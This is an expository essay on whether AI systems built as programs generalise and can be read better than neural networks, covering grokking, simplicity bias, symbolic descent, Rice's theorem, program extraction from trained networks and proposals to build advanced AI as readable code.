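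"Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies" revisits the experiments of four earlier papers and finds that simple changes to training let the neural networks generalise as well as the programs. In some cases it was enough to use a smaller network and give it the same few inputs as the program, because a network with many irrelevant inputs can come to depend on details that hold only in training. In others, the change was a reward that favoured safer behaviour. For example, a driving policy that learns to go slowly on one track is more likely to get round an unfamiliar one.

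These results remove much of the evidence for the original claim, because the programs had benefited from people's choice of inputs and rewards. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need an algorithmic structure such as a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end. To check that several kinds of bracket match in a long text, a program can add each opening bracket to a stack and remove it when its closing bracket appears. A network with a fixed number of units of limited precision runs out of memory when the brackets are nested deeply enough. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should include more tasks like this, since existing ones rarely test what programs are good at.

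### Deep learning as a search for programs

Gradient training may itself be a form of program search. In January 2026, Zach Furman set out the hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs built from reusable parts. He described the idea as already widespread among researchers at leading AI companies, and he collected the evidence for it.

His main example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. A small network learns addition on a clock face with, say, 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. The network trains on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all the training pairs right while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises quickly to almost 100 per cent.

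Neel Nanda and colleagues took one such network apart in 2023 and found a method based on trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few values of k. When c is correct, every cosine equals 1. Their network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five terms count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2. The circular pattern appears in the weights at around the time the network begins to generalise.

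This is strong evidence that gradient training can find an algorithm, but weaker evidence that it tends to find the shortest one. The expression "(a + b) % 113" gives the same answers in 13 characters. The trigonometric method is natural for a network because networks multiply and add real numbers. Other researchers later found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method for the same task. Nanda also trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and helps to remove the memorised answers, so some of the preference for a compact solution came from a setting that people chose.

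Furman also cites work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced its connections and found units that respond to cars by combining earlier units for wheels, windows and car bodies. These earlier units in turn combine detectors for edges and curves, and the same edge detectors help the network recognize many kinds of object. Researchers have found comparable mechanisms in language models. But they can report only the mechanisms they identify, and the unexplained parts of a network may work differently.

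Furman acknowledges that the hypothesis lacks a formal account. Nobody has a general definition of the program that a given set of weights carries out, since a network has no list of instructions. Nobody has a general explanation, either, of how a search that uses only local slopes reaches good programs in a vast space. Parity is a useful test because any such explanation would have to account for why gradient training finds the trigonometric method but misses the simpler parity rule on 50 bits. Furman suggests starting with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings behave identically. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, 2025) develops another framework, which uses algebra and geometry to explain how continuous changes to weights can produce discrete structure.

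In the comments on Furman's essay, a researcher trained in program synthesis objected to his use of that term, which has had an established meaning for decades. Courses on program synthesis teach brute-force enumeration first, but Furman had chosen the word "synthesis" because he thought gradient descent constructs programs rather than enumerating them. The commenter reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", found it much clearer, and was surprised that anyone would disagree with it. The commenter expected trained networks to be about as modular as living things or evolved programs, with many separate parts but also many fragile connections between them. Furman replied that many machine-learning practitioners still treat networks as black boxes that fit curves.

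### Whether gradient training favours short programs

One objection to Furman's picture is that gradient training works within a fixed amount of computation, and short programs are often slow. The shortest program for perfect chess tries every continuation and never finishes. A network has to answer after a fixed number of steps, perhaps 50 layers with 100 million multiplications in each. Gradient training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within that limit, but it doesn't favor weights that can be described in fewer bits. The result could be a large collection of rules of thumb that has no short description.

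Defenders of the simplicity view answer that simple functions take up more volume in the space of weights. If a simple function depends on only a few of the weights, the others can take almost any value, so a random starting point is more likely to be near it. Critics point to a network that is a single large matrix. Almost every random matrix computes a function whose shortest description is a list of the matrix's entries, so volume doesn't usefully favour simplicity there. Experiments can check whether the argument holds for a particular kind of network.

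In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave random weights to small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Some functions appeared repeatedly, which would almost never happen if every function were equally likely. The common ones had outputs that compress well. Chris Mingard and colleagues later estimated how often random weights would produce each function that fits a training set. Their estimates were close to how often gradient training ended at the same function.

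In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues searched for networks without using gradients. They drew random weights until a network classified every training image correctly, then tested it on new images. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The method works only for very small training sets, because each additional two-way label doubles the expected number of attempts. An unbiased guess gets 16 such labels right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

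Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found a limit to this result in 2024. Making networks wider improved generalisation under gradient training, but it didn't help randomly drawn networks in the same way. So at least in small experiments, much of the preference for simple functions comes from the network's design, while gradient training adds some preference of its own but mainly makes it computationally feasible to find a network that fits the data. In these studies, a function is "simple" if its outputs compress well, which doesn't mean that anyone could write it as a short, readable program.

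### Symbolic descent

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) describes gradient descent and program search as having opposite weaknesses. Gradient descent needs examples that cover the problem densely. Program search can work from very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The paper estimates that beating ARC by sampling programs from GPT-4o would take more than 100 million attempts per puzzle. Chollet wants a method that needs as few examples as program search but is as efficient as gradient descent.

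Some of their other claims have held up poorly. Chollet said at the time that language models couldn't adapt to even slightly unfamiliar problems, but trained models have since scored 95 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The point about data has held up better, since those models were trained on enormous amounts of it.

In January 2025 Chollet announced Ndea, a research company he had founded with Mike Knoop. He described its focus as "deep learning-guided program synthesis" in the announcement, which The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes. The aim had become more radical by April 2026, when a post by Ndea quoted Chollet as saying "We are trying to build a new branch of machine learning". He called this new branch an alternative to deep learning and named its method "Symbolic Descent".

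The quotation comes from a Y Combinator podcast interview. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of the interview, the method would look for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, following the minimum description length principle. Chollet expects such models to need less data, run more efficiently and generalise better. According to the summary, he estimates the chance of success at around 10 to 15 per cent.

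Ndea has apparently not published an algorithm or any results for symbolic descent. Its company profile, Y Combinator's *Ndea*, describes goals but no results. The central difficulty is finding a substitute for a slope when the candidates are discrete. Landers (2026), a member of Ndea's technical staff, says in *February 2026 Podcast Recap* that the real challenge is making the right parts of the search space searchable at all, which matters more than searching faster.

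*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) makes programs continuous during the search. Its system, NLI, learns its own programming language. A program is a sequence of tokens from a learned vocabulary, and a neural network executes them one at a time.

During the search, each position in the program holds a blend of tokens, such as 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of another. A small change to the blend makes a small change to the output, so the system can calculate a gradient. It makes a first guess from a few examples, improves the blends by gradient steps, and gradually shifts each one towards a single token.

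The researchers tested NLI on sequences of 20 symbols and deliberately made the test tasks different from the training tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers on the test tasks.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Best other method | NLI's first guess | NLI after gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 places | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 places | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
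| Single operations | Two operations combined | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

NLI's programs for shifting are partly readable. Token 231 appears to shift the sequence by one place and token 476 by two. The program for four places is 231, 476, 231, and the one for eight places, which is longer than any shift in training, uses 231 four times and 476 twice. But the tokens are defined by the weights of the network that executes them, so a reader has to work out what each one means from its effects. The tasks are also very simple.

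Program search without a neural network has also made some progress. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their purely symbolic system, which evolves programs that compress the examples, solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building researchers' own understanding into the system helped at first, but simpler methods that used more computation later did better.

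Many people read the essay as an argument for training ever larger networks and against program search. Domain-specific languages build human knowledge into the system, as do libraries like the 142 handwritten grid operations in the program that won the first ARC competition. A neural network replaced Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function.

Supporters of program search point out that Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that benefit from more computation. A system that invents its own building blocks, as DreamCoder does, depends less on its designers' knowledge than one with a fixed language. On this reading, Sutton's lesson counts against handwritten rules in any method, and it applies equally to a network whose designers built in their own theories of vision.

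The second reading is closer to what Sutton wrote, but it leaves out how much each method gains from extra computation. Knoop and Chollet say that the cost of computing has fallen a hundredfold every decade since 1940. With a hundred times more computation, a blind search can cover programs less than one character longer, while gradient training can use a network ten times larger and ten times as much data. Program search can benefit comparably only where partial credit or a good proposer keeps the required computation from doubling with each added bit of program length.

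Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. If he is right, no short program can directly encode everything a person can do, though a short program that learns to do these things may well exist.

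## What a short program lets a reader understand

Suppose a search did find a short program that behaves competently. How much a reader would then understand depends on what the reader wants to know, as even a policy of three lines can show. In MountainCar, a practice task for reinforcement learning, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out on the right. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for it. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest one:

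left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Anyone who knows school algebra can follow each step. Running the policy in one's head is harder, because every decision takes six multiplications. Readers also need the task's documentation to know what the symbols refer to, since the original code calls position and velocity s[0] and s[1].

Predicting what the policy does in new situations takes some effort. At the bottom of the valley, where p is −0.5, the policy pushes right unless the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009 units per step, and it coasts only near top speed. So around there it pushes roughly the way the car is already moving, which the reader has to infer because the three lines don't state it.

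A reader can also prove that the policy never pushes left when v is above 0.04. The score for "right" is higher than the score for "left" whenever v is greater than 0.0443p + 0.0133, and this threshold is always below 0.04 because p never exceeds 0.6. A proof that the car always gets out of the valley would also need the equations for the hill and the engine.

The table applies the same five aims to one example of each kind of program.

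| Aim | Learner (*microgpt*) | Code policy (MountainCar) | Code world model (rules of chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each step | yes | yes | yes |
| Run it in the head | no, training takes tens of millions of multiplications | with pencil and paper | yes, for a single move |
| Know what the symbols refer to | yes for the code, no for the 4,192 weights | yes, with the documentation | yes |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | the loss will fall, but not which names the network will invent | mostly, after some algebra | the next position exactly, but not who will win |
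| Prove a property | the slopes are correct | it never pushes left above a certain speed | no move increases the number of pieces |

### Antihydra

A program can be extremely short and still leave a basic question about its behaviour open. Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states that a member of the bbchallenge collaboration, which carried out the census of five-state machines, found in 2024. Its whole table fits on one line:

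1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA

Each group of six characters describes one state, from A to F. The first three characters apply when the machine reads a 0 and the last three when it reads a 1. Each three-character entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, except that three dashes mean halt. There are 25 options for each of the 12 entries, so the table contains about 56 bits.

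People have worked out what the machine calculates. Apart from some steps at the start, it does the following:

1. Begin with a = 8 and b = 0.
2. If a is even, add 2 to b. If a is odd, subtract 1 from b.
3. Halt if b is below zero.
4. Otherwise replace a with 3a/2, rounded down, and go back to step 2.

The values of a begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and those of b begin 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. Nobody has proved whether b ever falls below zero. If odd and even values of a were as random as coin flips, b would be about 500 after a thousand rounds, and the chance that it would ever fall below zero from there would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁵, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But the values of a aren't random, and no known method rules out a very long run of odd numbers. A reader can follow every step, knows what a and b count, and can predict with great confidence that the machine won't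 halt, but can't prove it.

### Rice's theorem and restricted languages

Somebody may settle Antihydra one day, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 sets a more general limit. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it ever outputs the action "fire".

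To see why, suppose a checker could do this for "fire". Someone could then write a policy that simulates a Turing machine and outputs "fire" only if that machine halts, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it halts. The same method would work for every Turing machine, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the proof tool Dafny to show that a short program with a loop correctly adds binary numbers of any length, including numbers it was never tested on.

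Restricted languages avoid part of the difficulty. If a language requires the number of rounds in each loop to be set before the loop starts, every program in the language halts. But it can still be hard to prove what a program outputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run Antihydra for n steps and output 1 if it has halted by then, or 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but proving that it outputs 0 for every n is the same open problem as proving that Antihydra never halts. The question becomes decidable when the number of possible inputs is also finite, because a computer could in principle try them all.

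Decision trees are much easier to check. A tree that compares measurements with thresholds divides all situations into boxes, one for each final branch, so a checker can go through them one at a time. Such policies are good candidates for proof. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) names easier reading and verification as the main advantages of writing policies as programs.

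A neural network of fixed size has no unlimited loops either, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about it. A useful question to settle about a lunar lander, for instance, would be whether it ever pushes towards the ground when it is already close to it. But the computation such proofs take grows exponentially with the number of parameters, according to a result by Pablo Barceló and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues tested this on small networks with 500 random questions per task, and the time needed for a proof rose roughly exponentially with the size of the network. They didn't time decision trees, because checking those takes different software, which would have made the comparison unfair.

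### Why the shortest program is obscure

Readers depend on redundancy such as descriptive names, repeated patterns and separate parts for separate jobs, all of which make a program longer than it has to be. The shortest program for a task has almost no redundancy, because anyone who found a regularity in its text could use it to write a shorter program. Apart from regularities too small to save space, the text would look random. The program would also reuse code for unrelated jobs wherever that saved space, so a reader would have to understand all of those jobs to see why the code is written as it is.

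*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) includes two C programs that list every selection from a set of items except the complete set. The clear version has 13 lines, and the other, a winning entry in a contest for obscure code, has four. The shorter program counts through the items using the first character of its own name instead of a new variable. It flips one bit in the first letter of each item to record which items are in the current selection.

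The language model GPT-4's explanation of the short version described items marked as "greater than normal" but didn't define the phrase. The contest rewards obscurity, so its winners aren't typical of short programs, but these tricks do save space. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, expects that compressing models of the world will instead bring out structure that people can read.

Length is only a rough guide to readability, even among very small formulas. For example, sin(sin x) is harder to read than x + 2, but Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) point out in *SymTorch* that both have the same number of parts.

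### A readable learner with an unreadable result

A reader can learn from the code of *microgpt*, for example, that the network it produces generates a name one character at a time, and that the probabilities for each character depend only on the characters before it. But the code doesn't contain the training data, and a reader can't work out from it which letter the network will give the highest probability after "Mar".

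A reader may not be able to tell what a network has learned by looking at its weights, even if it has learned something simple. Michaud and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks such as adding binary numbers, and looked for the smallest network that did each task without mistakes. The weights of these networks typically looked random.

Trained networks are hard to read partly because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. If a network needs to store two numbers, it can store their sum and difference instead, and later weights can undo the mixing. Training starts from random weights, so the final mixture is largely accidental. The trained network was not readable, even though the training code was short and the rule was one children learn at school.

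### Wentworth's argument about labels

People chose the names in most of the programs described so far. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks these names do most of the explaining. His essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a causal diagram of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how much it rains and how often people use the sprinkler, both of these make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand, but Wentworth argues as follows:

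1. The diagram is readable because of its labels. With random strings in place of "rain" and "sprinkler", it is much less clear.
2. The mathematics ignores the labels. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
3. Interpreting a system means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world, for instance by finding a part of a network that responds specifically to trees.
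4. This is the same problem for a diagram without labels as for a neural network, and nobody is better at solving it for one than for the other.

He concludes that logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than neural networks. Labels can even be harmful, because someone who sees a node called "tree" may assume it represents trees without checking.

The same caution applies to programs that language models write, which are full of plausible names. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Although the programs use concepts from psychology and game theory, the researchers treat them as hypotheses that fit the data and do not claim that the players actually decide this way.

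Wentworth's first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is more doubtful, because knowing what symbols refer to is only part of understanding a system. A commenter on the essay argued that an inference procedure restricts the kinds of computation a system can do, while a neural network has no such restriction. Someone replied by restating the argument with an example. If researchers discovered that a neural network carries out Bayesian inference, a standard way of updating probabilities, on a huge diagram, that would be great progress even if nobody knew what the diagram's nodes stood for. Anyone who uses such a diagram from the start already has this knowledge. The person replying found this a decent argument, but added that without the inference procedure, the diagram is a circuit, as a neural network is.

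Another commenter thought that the important word in "deep learning" was "learning". A person could in principle choose a meaning for every unit in a small neural network and set the weights to match, and that network would be readable. The models people call interpretable are usually designed by hand. A program found by search isn't, so in that respect it is closer to a trained network than to a hand-drawn diagram.

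### Fewer parameters, and how far that helps

Steven Byrnes agrees with much of Wentworth's essay but objects that the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. If the program has a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either. If working out the meaning of one parameter took a minute, five would take five minutes, 5,000 would take about two working weeks, and a trillion would take nearly two million years.

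Byrnes expects a human-level system to have billions of unlabelled parts, which would put it at the unreadable end of this range even if it were symbolic. Researchers have built readable programs that generate handwritten characters, but he thinks a similar model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated. It would have to include the usual colour of tyres, rules about what to wear, and which inequality to try on a mathematical problem. Automatic labelling could help with simple concepts, but he doubts that anyone could name in English the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics.

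In the same discussion, the writer Gwern suggested the rule "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful". Byrnes thinks this is an exaggeration and would say only that such a model is too simple for general intelligence.

A researcher who works on probabilistic programming considers three large programs far more interpretable than trained networks, though perhaps no single person fully understands any of them. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models how epidemics spread around the world.

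These examples are good evidence that a useful program can be both large and readable. But people wrote these simulators piece by piece, and somebody understood each piece before adding it. No search has produced a readable program on that scale, and the researcher acknowledged that program synthesis is still in its infancy. All three simulators are also world models. A policy that used GLEAMviz well would have to decide when to close schools, which the simulator doesn't do.

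### Tests with people and language models

Bashir and colleagues observe that researchers have usually just printed a code policy and claimed it is interpretable. They propose an automatic test of interpretability. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, without going through it line by line. Another copy gets only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to reconstruct the program. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon. The score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's, using the best of five attempts.

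On ten classic tasks, such as sorting and finding prime numbers, GPT-4 rebuilt every clear program correctly and none of the obscure ones. Since GPT-4 had certainly seen many sorting programs, it may only have had to recognise them.

The policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game, are a better test. Bashir and colleagues also added lines to each policy that have no effect on its behavior. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original and how often it got the same match result.

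| Policies | Measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | same action | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 20 found by search | same result | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 10 written by people | same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 written by people | same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A different policy picked at random from the same search chose the same action 73% of the time. So with 23 useless lines added, GPT-4's explanation did no better on this measure than one of these randomly picked policies. Shortening a program can make it easier or harder to read. Removing useless lines from a MicroRTS policy helps the reader, but squeezing a C program from 13 lines into four does not.

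Bashir and colleagues say that studies with people, rather than GPT-4, should remain the gold standard. Two later studies used people. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning were shown a decision tree and situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and tried to work out which action the tree would choose. *ReShap* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment with 50 participants. Each person had four trials. The experiments test whether people can run a policy in their heads while looking at its text. They used only one game and one tree, so they can't show how people's accuracy changes as programs get longer, or whether trees are easier than other kinds of program.

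Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that don't require readers. They used a program's running time as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole program. They first wrote out about 40,000 policies as plain Python, with no hidden library code.

Decision trees were easier to understand than small neural networks when judged by running time, but the networks could be easier when judged by size, because a tree has to contain every branch even though each decision uses only one path. A balanced tree with 1,024 final branches has 1,023 tests, but a reader needs only ten of them to find one action. The best compromise between performance and simplicity was a tree in Pong and a small network in the lunar lander task. None of these policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 measurements as input.

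Some researchers limit the size of their programs so that people can understand them. The scheduling policies in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) have a maximum depth of four, although deeper programs could perform better. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that match the neural networks they imitate and that people can explain and edit. Editing a program successfully is a demanding test of understanding because the editor has to predict what the change will do.

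### Two heuristics from FunSearch

A program can be hard to understand for reasons that measurements in bytes and seconds don't capture. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to understand the rules that FunSearch had found for packing items into bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had said that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable.

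One rule packs items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150. It is a list of conditions on the space that would be left in a bin, each with its own score. Herrmann and Pallez found that the conditions for spaces between 7 and 21 units never affect the choice, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. The rule therefore reduces to two instructions. If an item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, it goes in one of the fullest such bins. Otherwise, it goes in the first bin where it would leave more than 21.

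The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with less than 20 units left can't take anything else, so the rule closes a bin only when little space is wasted. A simplified version written by Herrmann and Pallez used the same number of bins as the original in 68.8 per cent of tests and differed by fewer than two bins in the rest. A reader who knows why the rule works can also predict when it will do badly. With fewer than about 90 items, it does worse than best fit because too few items arrive to fill the bins it has left open.

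The other rule was much harder to read, despite being only a few lines of code. It uses the item's size s, the space b in each bin and the maximum capacity c to calculate

(b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. Up to this point, the rule chooses an exact fit if there is one and opens a new bin otherwise. But the next line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so a bin's priority now depends on which bin precedes it. Herrmann and Pallez say they couldn't get past this line by reading the code, and needed several sets of experiments to find out how the rule behaves.

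They then designed their own rule with two adjustable numbers, which they report is simpler, performs better and works on a wider range of problems. They found no earlier work that built on the rules from FunSearch, although hundreds of papers had cited them. So experts could follow every step of a short program that had meaningful names for the items and bins and still not see what it would do.

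*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large hypercubes inside another mathematical structure. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than the earlier ones, and the mathematicians then had to "decompile" the Python code into something with human meaning.

### Reading programs out of trained networks

A different route is to train a neural network first and then extract a program from it. MIPS, the system that Michaud and colleagues built, does this automatically for small recurrent networks that process lists of bits or whole numbers:

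1. It looks for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, for example by undoing the kind of mixing that makes weights look random.
3. It records the network's internal states. If they form tight clusters, it replaces each cluster with a few bits or whole numbers.
4. It looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the steps from one state to the next, and puts them into a Python program.

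In the network that adds binary numbers, the internal states form four clusters, which two bits can label. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers and b as one of the stored bits, the extracted program is essentially

output = 1 if b + c + d is odd, otherwise 0

new b = 1 if b + c + d is greater than 1, otherwise 0

This is the usual method of adding with a carry. Nothing in the program labels b as the carry, but a reader can recognise it from what it does. This partly answers Wentworth, because the reader can recover the meaning from the structure alone. Doing so is easier in arithmetic, though, where the symbols don't refer to anything outside the calculation. A reader could seldom work out from structure alone that a variable stands for trees.

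MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the 62 by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had already learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to extract a program from nearly half of the networks that contained a complete solution. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities that didn't form clusters.

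The simplification step can determine whether the result is readable. One program extracted for the task of summing the last five numbers keeps five variables, which start at values such as 198 and 483, and mixes them in every round. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

Tan and colleagues' SymTorch software makes fewer assumptions about a network. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part and uses an evolutionary search to find a formula that fits them. In one experiment, networks learned to predict how particles move in two dimensions. The networks computed a "message" for each pair of particles, and SymTorch was used to find a formula for that message and look for the force law in it.

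When each message had two numbers, as many as a force has in two dimensions, the search found the right form for both numbers under all four force laws tested. It succeeded for only four of the eight numbers it examined when messages had 100, and some of those formulas were incomplete. Yet the two kinds of network predicted the motion about equally well, with average errors of 0.25 and 0.26 for a force that weakens in proportion to distance. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that anyone can read the law out of a network. The search benefited greatly from the designers knowing how many numbers a force needs.

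Language models are much harder. Tan and colleagues had a small one, Llama-3.2-1B, add pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. The correct formula, x + y, was among the candidates, but the automatic selection procedure picked a complicated one that includes a sine. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors by the model, but a reader can't easily tell whether the terms reflect such errors or are an accident of the fit.

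Tan and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward blocks in three of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, with formulas. A feed-forward block transforms the information about each word separately. The perplexity rose from 10.62 to 13.76, which means the model became about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nearly 14 equally likely continuations instead of 11. When they instead replaced each of the three blocks with a function that outputs its input unchanged, the perplexity rose to 17.59.

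Almost all of the loss came from compressing the data before the formula search. The search can't handle the 1,536 numbers that go into each block, so Tan and colleagues compressed them to 32, and the outputs to eight. The compression raised the perplexity by 3.11, and the formulas added only 0.03. But each of the 32 inputs is a mixture of all 1,536 original numbers and has no obvious meaning. Even if the compression had lost nothing, a reader would have 24 formulas for three of the 28 blocks and would still have to work out what their variables stand for.

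## Proposals to build advanced AI as readable code

Formulas extracted from a trained language model contain variables that nobody has named. Some AI safety researchers would rather build advanced AI directly as readable code instead of as a neural network. They disagree about whether the code should come from a language model whose changes people review, a compression process that turns data into a program, or people who work out the algorithms themselves.

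### Constructability

In April 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed a method they call constructability. A language model writes a system in ordinary code and improves it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they become part of the program. Early versions could still contain a few small networks for narrow tasks. The argument that this could work runs roughly as follows:

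1. Stockfish became far stronger while its code stayed about the same length, so a system can become superhuman without growing out of control.
2. Language models can write code for behaviour that used to require training.
3. A general system might need about 100 million lines of code, roughly the size of Apple's operating system macOS.
4. Coding models will become good enough to write and check that much code.
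5. Developers could therefore build capable AI systems that people can read and modify.

Two systems partly support the claim about language models. In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions, formulas that score a simulated robot's movements. These formulas were short and outperformed ones written by human experts. But a neural network then learns to move the robot, so the readable formula doesn't control the robot directly. In Voyager, GPT-4 plays the game Minecraft by writing functions and collecting them in a library. The functions act in the game, but GPT-4 still decides what to do next. Gédéon and Segerie propose checking the whole program before running it and removing dangerous skills, such as fighting people.

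The figure of 100 million lines comes from an estimate of how much a person knows. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million, and each might take ten lines of code. The number of concepts is generous, because 20 years contain only 10.5 million minutes, including time asleep. Ten lines per concept is much harder to defend, since "dog" is one concept and recognising dogs in photographs still takes a trained network.

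Apple can manage that much code, but no single employee has read it all. At five seconds a line, reading 100 million lines would take about 70 working years, so AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing. Gédéon and Segerie also want the code tested as thoroughly as SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, their system would need 59 billion lines of tests.

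### Whether a capable system has to be a network

Gédéon and Segerie's argument depends on what they call "non-connectionism scalability", which is whether a system made of separate, explainable modules can perform as well and as generally as a connectionist one. A connectionist system, such as a language model, gets its abilities from a large number of densely connected units. A plain-code program that beat AlphaZero at Go, or GPT-2 at language, would be strong evidence that a modular system can match connectionist ones.

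Gédéon and Segerie point out that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. However, the grandmasters added these concepts to the enormous skill they already had, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could write down everything AlphaZero knows. Gédéon and Segerie's own prototype, the flower detector made of nameable parts, did worse than an ordinary small network.

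They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, build a graph of which visual features make up which objects. In one part of the graph, a construction company's details and safety warnings indicate a posted sign, and the sign indicates a temporary fence. The graph grew in proportion to the number of pictures Claude had seen, but they think Claude could keep it compact by reorganising it periodically. One commenter wanted a test with text instead of images, such as a plain-code replacement for one of the tiny language models that write children's stories.

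Steven Byrnes doubts that success would help much. In the comments on *Goal*, he imagines replacing a 100-million-weight image classifier with five million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. He thinks the code would be only slightly easier to understand.

The prediction about coding models looks much stronger in 2026 than it did in 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, though nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figure.

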